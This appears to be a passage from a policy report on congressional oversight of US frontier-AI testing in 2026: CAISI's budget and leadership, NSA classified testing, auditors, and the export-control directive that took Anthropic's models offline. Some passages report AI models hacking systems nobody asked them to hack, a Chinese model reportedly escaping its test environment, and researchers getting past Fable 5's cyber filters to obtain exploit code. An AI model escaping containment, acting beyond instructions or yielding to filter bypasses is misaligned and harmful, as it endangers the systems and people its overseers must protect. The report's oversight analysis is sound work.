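Obernolte, who thought CAISI would need close to $100 million a year, can quote Kratsios's answer in budget arguments. But nearly every agency could benefit from more resources, and Kratsios did not say what CAISI was unable to do with the money it had. A follow-up could have asked which evaluations its staff had shortened or turned down in the past year.

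### The national framework he would not describe

In December 2025, Trump told Kratsios and David Sacks, then his AI adviser, to recommend legislation for a national AI standard that would override many state laws. This standard is separate from the voluntary framework for testing models, which did not yet exist. At the January hearing, Obernolte asked what the administration's vision was and how power should be divided between the federal government and the states.

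Kratsios answered by explaining why a framework was needed, chiefly because small companies can't afford to comply with 50 sets of rules. He then listed three kinds of state law it should leave alone: child safety, AI computing and data infrastructure, and the states' own purchases of AI. Trump had already named all three in his order. Kratsios said he looked forward to working with Congress "over the next weeks and months". Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* reported that he did not specify what the standard would cover or when the recommendations would be ready.

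The committee therefore learned almost nothing that was not already in the order. This was partly its own fault, because members asked for a "vision," which is easy to describe in general terms, and none of them asked for a delivery date.

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, learned a little more by asking a narrower question. He thought the order had given Kratsios the job of helping to decide which state laws were "onerous", and he asked what part of the Constitution gave an OSTP director power over state legislatures. Kratsios corrected him, saying the Secretary of Commerce would decide in consultation with the OSTP director. Beyer then asked whether Kratsios would have any say in the criteria, and Kratsios called it "a process to be determined". Members learned from these answers which official to question, and that the administration had threatened to sue states and withhold money before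 settling how it would choose them.

### What the written answers added

Five senators sent Kratsios 24 numbered questions after the September hearing. His answers were most useful when a senator asked for facts. When Cantwell asked what progress the administration had made on training workers, he replied that the Labor Department had identified more than 120 apprenticeship programmes centred on AI, with over 2,045 apprentices. When Hickenlooper asked about plans for data centres on federal land, Kratsios named four sites.

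Kratsios revealed less when the senators asked for his opinion. Hickenlooper asked him to say "yes or no" whether the White House would need new executive orders to carry out the AI plan, and Kratsios replied that OSTP was still coordinating the work. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked him in person to work on a bill she was sponsoring with John Thune, the Republican leader, and he said he was "happy to work on that". When Thune asked in writing about what appears to be the same bill, Kratsios replied that he looked forward to working on "any legislation" that promoted American leadership in AI.

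Agency staff usually draft written answers, and other offices check them. This helps with statistics but removes anything that sounds like a commitment. A committee interested in model testing should therefore request numbers, dates and lists in writing, and use the hearing to ask for positions and reasons. In the 24 questions, only Cantwell asked about CAISI by name, and she asked about the centre's future, not its work.

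### Two hearings without a serving official

On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on frontier models and cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) lists four witnesses, and the Republican majority's notice has the same names:

- Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group
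- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies founded
- Jack Cable, head of the software security company Corridor
- Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whom the Democrats invited

The chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said Trump was right to act because the government "cannot be the last to understand" what these models can do. He described a model so dangerous that its developer had withheld it from the public and shared it with about 50 large companies, so the companies could fix their flaws first. Ogles also said "a central oversight question" for the panel would be how CISA turned early access to models into practical help for critical infrastructure operators (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

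Nobody from CISA was there to answer the question. Cable had once advised the agency but could not speak for it. The scheme was only two days old, so an official might have had little to say about results, but could have said who at CISA was in charge and how many people were working on the scheme.

Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected in her *Hearing Statement* (Ramirez, 2026) that companies were developing AI with "nearly no standards, rules, or regulations". Legis1 reports in its summary of the hearing that Democrats called the voluntary approach dangerously insufficient. Republicans and Democrats agreed that the models posed a security risk but disagreed about whether a voluntary scheme could deal with it. Questioning the four witnesses could not settle this, because none of them ran the scheme.

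Company witnesses can still help with oversight of the government. Google DeepMind had signed an agreement with CAISI the month before, so a member could ask Joyce, or a colleague closer to the testing, how long CAISI kept a model and whether its feedback was useful. A committee could then compare that account with the agency's. But companies have reasons to be tactful about the officials who test their products, so their praise is weaker evidence than a specific complaint.

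Six months later the disagreement had sharpened, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had carried out a series of hacks. Two House Oversight subcommittees held a joint hearing, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (House Oversight Committee, 2026), on December 2, 2026. *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* (White) lists four witnesses, again none of them serving officials: Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, formerly the Federal Trade Commission's chief technologist; Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation; Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology; and Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

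Democrats promised investigations and new rules once they take over in January. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Maxwell Frost of Florida said companies could not claim their models were too strong to control if they left gaps in their own systems. Plummer asked Congress to require tests for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, reports of serious incidents, and access for independent evaluators. Members were already preparing bills with similar requirements.

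Republicans replied that the government was not using the laws it had. Eric Burlison of Missouri pointed to existing laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers, and wanted to know where they fell short before Congress wrote new ones. He also doubted that a rule that takes two or three years to write would still fit the technology when it came into force. Chilson agreed that Congress should use existing laws. He argued that the hacks resulted from human decisions, because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. In his view, the Federal Trade Commission could already investigate a developer with careless security.

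One of Burlison's examples, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, weakens his argument. The act, which is the main law against hacking, requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and Johnson notes that in many of the reported cases no human had asked the AI agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the act to cover developers for this reason. Burlison's point about slow rules applies more to detailed technical standards than to a duty to report incidents, which would not go out of date so quickly. Neither objection defeats Chilson's argument about careless operators, and he accepted that regulators might need a clearer duty to reduce grave risks if current law proved too weak.

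The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department could help establish whether agencies are neglecting their powers, because they know how many AI companies they have investigated over these incidents and why they dropped any cases. Burlison asked a good question, where the laws were inadequate, but he needed an enforcement official there to answer it. Leiserson said that until the government implements a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, it might learn of attacks on private companies only "in some soda straw way". An official was also needed on this point, since CISA is responsible for that law and could have explained the delay.

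### Questions that pin an official down

Most of the best and worst questions at the two Kratsios hearings concerned subjects other than model testing, but members can reuse the forms.

1. Ask who decides, and ask again if the answer is an institution. Senator Peters wanted to know who would judge which state AI laws were "prudent". Kratsios said the agencies. Peters asked who in the agencies, and got "the Secretaries". He then asked whether the plan assigned the decision to anyone, and Kratsios conceded that the plan was a set of recommendations. On testing: "Who decided to exempt open-weight models from the voluntary framework?"

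2. Ask about the official's own part. Beyer did this when he asked whether Kratsios would have a say in the criteria for state laws. On testing, a member can ask Kratsios how many times the NSA has consulted him, as the President's science adviser, about a covered model.

3. Ask one thing at a time. Zoe Lofgren put five questions about Grok to Kratsios in a single turn, among them whether he had briefed the President. He said he was not involved in buying it, recommended a memo and skipped the briefing. Had she asked about the briefing alone, his silence would have been obvious.

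4. Ask for a document and set a date. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked whether Kratsios would give the committee his summary of regulations that hold back AI. "Yes, certainly," he said. She didn't ask when, and the summary is not in the printed record. He may have sent it separately. With the voluntary framework, a member should name the day.

5. Read the document aloud. When Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked what the administration meant by "truthful" AI output, Kratsios referred her to a budget office memo three times and said he did not know its details. She gave up her remaining time. If she had quoted a sentence from the memo, he would have had to explain or disown it. This form needs the text, so a committee should get the voluntary framework before it calls the witness.

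6. Get the rule, then put a real case. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked whether a model that said its developer had trained it to hold a political view would break Trump's ban on biased AI in government. Kratsios said it would if it was not truthful and accurate. Markey then quoted Grok saying that xAI had tried to make it appeal to the right, and got another conditional yes before his time ran out. On testing, the pair would be: "What does the NSA do if a developer releases a covered model without offering early access? Has that happened?"

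7. Save yes-or-no questions for facts. Senator Rosen asked Kratsios to commit to keeping AI that spreads antisemitic conspiracy theories out of federal agencies. He committed to carrying out the President's order, and when she said that was not an answer, he told her they were talking about the same thing. An official can reword a promise, but it is harder to reword a date. "Had the government finished testing Astra when OpenAI released it?" leaves him with yes, no or "I don't know", and he can correct the last of these in writing.

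## Checking the agencies that test the models

In July, Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources, but nobody asked him what it lacked. Committees can learn much of this from budget documents, auditors and CAISI's own publications. CAISI is easier to check than the NSA, which leads the classified testing and discloses far less.

### CAISI's legal basis, money and staff

No statute establishes CAISI. It rests on a Commerce Department press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and on NIST's general powers to develop measurements and standards. Neither the current nor the proposed organisation chart in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* includes CAISI. Members who want to judge its work therefore have to measure it against what the administration has promised and what appropriators have funded.

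In the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending act, appropriators set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST could have spent less than $10 million on CAISI. The administration's April 2026 request for fiscal year 2027 would raise CAISI's budget by about $16 million, to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee charter for the July hearing. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations.

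| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's budget | About $11 million | $27 million |
| Budget for all NIST's AI work | $56 million | $73 million |
| Posts in all NIST's AI work | 93 | 127 |

The 93 posts cover everyone at NIST who works on AI, and the budget tables don't show how many are at CAISI. A member should ask for that number, and how many of the CAISI staff run tests. The 34 new posts would also take time to fill. NIST expects only 25 full-time years of work from them in 2027.

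Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's annual funding, according to an Associated Press report that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. That would be roughly $80 million, not far from the $100 million that Obernolte thought CAISI needed. Even with its full 2027 request, CAISI would have about a third of the British figure.

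Congress may not provide the full amount. The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would provide $725 million for NIST's research, excluding members' local projects, which is $119 million less than in 2026, according to the committee's Democrats. CAISI could still grow within the smaller total, but only if other NIST laboratories shrank further.

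### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through onboarding at the time. A department official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to go another way. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said he was reportedly pushed out after four days in the job.

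Many people suspected that Burns was replaced because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his past employer. Earlier in the year, officials had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". This evidence is circumstantial, and the department has never said that his work at Anthropic was the reason. If Burns had not formally started, the department could truthfully tell an investigator that it has no record of removing him. A request for every message about his selection and replacement would avoid that problem.

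According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the department confirmed on July 20 that Fall had resigned after about three months. It gave no explanation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director of CAISI that month, according to ANSI (2026), the American standards body. He still held both posts in early November, and no permanent successor is publicly known. Raman is a mechanical engineer, and because he also runs NIST, which has about 2,700 positions, he can give CAISI only part of his attention. Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly co-manage CAISI with him.

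Explaining the move of three CAISI officials into White House offices, a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI, according to CNA. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and money. Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Nobody quoted in the report cited a finding that had been changed, but outsiders would struggle to spot one because they don't see the drafts.

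### What CAISI stopped publishing

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. The Journal's unnamed sources identified Cairncross as one of the officials responsible, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

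The instruction came amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons. That is a reasonable ground for withholding some details, since a report on how a model broke into a network might teach others to do the same. But the administration has not made this argument publicly. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Some officials thought the order gave another group the work CAISI was already doing.

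CAISI still published some work. On July 17 NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. That month CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In October NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take actions nobody told them to take. CAISI is also taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users.

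So the Associated Press overstated the change in November when it reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The pause probably applied mostly to American models, since NIST's recent announcements include no evaluations of them. The centre had never published many of those evaluations. In late 2024, under its old name, it and the British institute published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but it never released most of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026.

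The administration's own documents are the best material for questions about the pause. Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The administration requested the $5 million for publishing two months before the reported order. A member could ask Raman whether the pause has ended, which finished reports CAISI is holding, and whether he still wants the $5 million.

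### The Budd and Khanna letters

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26 (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's part in testing and argued for openness as a way to compete with China. He said that American researchers build on published findings and that CAISI's report on weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

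Budd asked the two officials to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He asked no questions and set no deadline. But he did send copies of the letter to the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the Director of the NSA, whom the five senators left out in August. CAISI published its two assessments of Chinese models within about five weeks, but it might have done so without the letter.

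Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 and asked for answers by September 1. The letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), contained a narrower complaint than Budd's. Khanna accepted that CAISI was still evaluating Chinese models in public, but cited reports that it no longer published what it found about propaganda and censorship. He asked four questions:

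1. What justified the removal of Burns and Fall, the removal of documentation about testing agreements with companies, and the block on publishing assessments?
2. How does the department respond to Kimi K3's security weaknesses, including its reported escape from a test environment, and how will it prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models?
3. How will the department measure and reduce the risks of advanced Chinese open-weight models while CAISI has no permanent director?
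4. Will CAISI test future Chinese models for their ability to produce disinformation and propaganda?

The first question contains the most important facts but is easy to deflect. Khanna put three actions into one question and attributed both departures to the White House, although the department had described Fall's as a resignation. Lutnick could dispute that claim and leave the rest of the question unanswered. Khanna should have asked separately about the missing documentation, requesting a copy of whatever CAISI took down and the name of the person who ordered its removal.

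The fourth question is clear, but it asks only whether CAISI would run tests, and Khanna was worried that CAISI had stopped publishing these results. A "yes" would fully answer the question even if no one outside the government ever saw the results again.

It is unclear whether either letter got a reply. When the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about CAISI in November, it got only a general statement about Trump's Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. Khanna's party will hold the select committee's chair in January, so he or a successor could ask the questions again under subpoena.

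### When the NSA does the testing

CAISI's staff can discuss their unclassified evaluations at an open hearing. But under the classified process, the committees most familiar with CAISI may not see the most important results.

Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, without security clearances, although House members must first sign a secrecy oath. Their staff do need clearances. In practice, agencies brief the committees that oversee them and the appropriators who fund them, so a member of the House Science Committee has no routine access to the NSA's assessments. House members outside the Intelligence Committee can ask it for permission to read its files.

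Even the Intelligence committees' claim is uncertain. They have a legal right to information about "intelligence activities", but the NSA also protects American networks and could describe testing an American company's model as cybersecurity work. Armed Services would then be the safer committee to rely on. The two panels could settle this by asking the NSA in writing which mission it tests models under and which committees it reports the results to.

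A member who has had a closed briefing can say that it took place and whether it was reassuring, as long as those facts are not classified themselves, but cannot reveal the details. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how their government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not say what that interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's mass collection of phone records.

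Members have ways to disclose more. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings, which is why Senator Mike Gravel could read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. Their chamber can still punish them, and the agency may stop briefing them. Either Intelligence committee can vote to release classified information. The President then has five days to object, and if he does, the full chamber decides. The House committee used this rule in 2018 to release a Republican memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and Trump did not object. He would probably be less willing to allow the release of test results that embarrassed his own programme.

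Secrecy also prevents outsiders from criticising the tests. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI described its methods and margins of error, so other researchers could dispute the conclusions. Such scrutiny is useful because testers can easily measure the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar flaw, few people outside the government will be able to notice it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, and without clearances they can't check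 those reviews either.

The NSA could publish some facts about the classified process without helping an attacker, such as how many models it has designated as covered and how many days each test took. Neither would reveal the benchmark or the threshold. A committee should ask the agency to write an unclassified summary alongside each classified report, because a summary is much harder to get afterwards, when every sentence needs a separate review.

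### Auditors inside and outside the agencies

GAO can read records that an agency would be slow to send to a committee, and its auditors can spend months on one programme. It starts with reviews that Congress orders by law, then takes requests from committee leaders, giving chairs and ranking members the same priority. Cantwell or Lofgren could therefore ask for a review of CAISI now, without waiting for January.

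In February 2026, two House Republicans, House Science chairman Brian Babin and Obernolte, asked GAO to review federal and state laws on AI, including older laws that could apply to it, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Seek GAO Review of State and Federal AI Regulations* (2026). The review could help answer Burlison's question about where existing laws fall short, but the two members did not ask GAO to examine CAISI or the testing of models. It is unclear how far GAO has got with the review.

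Congress could ask GAO which planned tests evaluators left out for each model CAISI tested in 2026, and why. GAO could also compare the testers' warnings with what happened after release. This would take too long to affect any particular model, but it could show whether 30 days is enough time for testing.

GAO has less power over the White House and intelligence work. It can sue an agency for records, but not for records about activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, ruling that the head of GAO had no standing. GAO had asked whom the task force met with, a request much like asking which companies commented on the voluntary framework.

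The Commerce Department, the Defense Department and the NSA each have an inspector general, who works inside the agency and has a legal right to its records. Inspectors general are suited to questions about misconduct or pressure, such as who told CAISI to stop publishing, in what words, and which finished reports it held back. The Commerce inspector general could search the department's emails and interview evaluators, who might speak more freely than at a hearing.

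However, the order reportedly came from Cairncross, and the Executive Office of the President has no inspector general. The Commerce Department's inspector general could establish what the department received, but not easily why the White House sent it. Moving three CAISI officials to the White House would put more of the events outside the inspector general's reach. At the Defense Department, the Secretary can stop an audit on national security grounds, though Congress must receive notice within 30 days. The President can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's.

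NIST's annual budget submission includes an exhibit on how far it has carried out recommendations from its inspector general and GAO, so a member can look up whether NIST acted on a finding before questioning Raman about it.

### Budgets, nominees and required reports

Appropriators write instructions in the reports and statements that accompany spending bills. These usually lack the force of law, but agencies tend to follow them because the same members decide next year's funding. In the 2026 act, appropriators also required a spending plan from the NIST director, according to Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy. They could ask for one for CAISI that lists how much the centre spent on testing each quarter and how many evaluators it employed. If they wanted to end the pause, they could use the law itself to bar CAISI from spending money on withholding finished evaluations unless an official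 certifies a specific security risk.

The annual act that funds the Commerce Department has long required it to notify appropriators 15 days before it uses money to rename an office or relocate employees. Appropriators can check whether the department notified them of the change of name to CAISI and of any move of its officials to the White House, and ask for an explanation if it did not.

Congress also needs to check the agencies that work with the testers, especially CISA, which is supposed to help hospitals and utilities use covered models. In June, the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's "gutting of agencies" undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. On November 12, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA and included protections for its staffing. They could ask how many CISA employees work on early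 access to models.

Senators could not use a confirmation hearing to get promises from Raman about the pause because they confirmed him to run NIST on May 18, before the reported order to stop publishing and two months before he also took over CAISI. They could ask the next nominee for NIST, the NSA or CISA: "If the White House tells you to withhold or change a finished evaluation, will you inform this committee?" If the nominee refused to promise that, senators would at least know that they might not be told.

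A report required by law is the most regular of these tools, because agencies must still submit it when committee chairs lose interest. Congress could order the NSA and CAISI to report every six months, with a classified annex, how many models they tested and for how many they finished testing by the day of release. Agencies often send such reports late. Because they would be reporting on their own work, a sensible law would also require GAO to check the figures against their test records.

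## Overseeing restrictions imposed outside the voluntary framework

Regular reports on testing would omit the most forceful step officials took in 2026. The order Trump signed on June 2 disclaims any mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law, which the order did not change, to require Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Within hours, nobody in the world could use them. Officials have also asked companies, without publicly citing any law, to hold back a model or pause research.

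### June 2026 by date

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. This cooperation did not prevent the later directive to suspend access.

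Researchers at Amazon got past Fable's filters and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The letter required the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person" wherever located, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

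In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick eased the restrictions, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and letting its foreign employees use that model. Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He also wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

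He lifted the controls entirely on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research.

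OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter. The National Cyber Director's office and OSTP had asked it to, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first such request before an American model's launch. Around 20 companies got access at first. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their names with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. A committee should find out which account is right, because if OpenAI only shared the names, it still chose the companies itself.

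When the limit ended in July, a White House official disputed that the administration had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

### How export law reached an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through regulations, in which "technology" covers information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

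Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats the designs as exported to India. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

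The department normally publishes new controls as rules. It can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreign person was unprecedented.

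Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The weakest step in this reasoning is the claim that using a model counts as exporting it. A customer types a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that remote use of software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in late June. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use,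 which suggests that its supporters thought the bureau lacked the power to control it.

The department's best answer is probably that access to a model could give away some of the technology behind it through distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument because the regulations do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

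Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the legal framework "facially plausible". He suggested that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, such as information needed to use hacking tools, which would support a ban on those answers. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. The rule on military-intelligence users poses another difficulty, because it concerns particular countries and Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians and Germans.

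Courts have little room to review export-control decisions because the statute exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections under which companies usually sue agencies, as its text on GovInfo shows. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that licensing decisions under that law were "final and unreviewable". Challengers can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute, but these claims are hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend restrictions on a Chinese textile company because the company had not shown that officials broke a clear and mandatory limit in the law.

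Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, claiming that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably left nothing for a judge to block. No ruling on the main legal question is publicly known. Anthropic complied and negotiated, as most companies would if their best product were offline. If the department uses the same theory again, it may again settle before a judge reaches the question. A congressional committee is therefore more likely than a court to examine the theory soon.

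### What notice Congress is owed

The President must tell the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees in advance about proposed changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4821*. A letter to one company does not change the regulations, so the department can argue that it did not have to notify the committees on June 12. Six days later, four House members were still relying on "publicly available accounts" and experts to describe what the department had done.

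The relevant chairs and ranking members can still request the department's findings afterwards, under the provision that Democrats cited in the Nvidia inquiry. The act also requires the department to report to Congress by December 31 each year on how it carried out export controls in the previous fiscal year. The 2026 fiscal year ended on September 30, so the report due this month should cover the Anthropic episode. If it doesn't, a committee could start by asking the department about the omission in January.

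Other agencies may not have had a say either. At a budget hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). But the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. The four House members had written to Lutnick that the law requires an interagency process and public notice before officials treat models as an emerging technology. They asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. Kessler's answer covers only "is informed" letters in general, so that question is still worth pressing.

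### The security case and the objections to it

Lutnick's reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's description of the models partly supports this. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. A reliable way past the filters would have given that ability to anyone with an account. Speed also matters because officials cannot recall an attack plan once a model has given it to a spy agency.

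David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave the fullest public defence. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic, by contrast, says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

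Anthropic then tested how dangerous Amazon's examples were. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These results are good evidence that the examples gave attackers nothing new. They do not show that the technique would have failed on harder targets, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome.

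CAISI's view could help settle the dispute. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said CAISI did such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true if CAISI tested the safeguards after June 12, or if someone else judged the risk before then. The dates on CAISI's test records would show which explanation is correct.

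The strongest criticism of the controls is that they were unpredictable. The government acted three days after the release of a model it had helped test, and it published no standard for other developers to follow. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter on June 14 asking officials to lift the controls and adopt a new process for judging AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Some people suspected a vendetta because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the controls. But Hegseth's reaction is not evidence of why Lutnick acted. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a transparent process.

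The complaint about appeals is also well founded. Anthropic could ask Lutnick to reconsider, but no independent official had the job of reviewing his decision, and the law kept most claims out of court.

There is less evidence that the restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August noted, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office, that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 letter. The rise reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behaviour. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. He thought the administration's unpredictability made the problem worse, but added that Beijing might also cut foreign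 customers off from its best models.

### Requests without a letter

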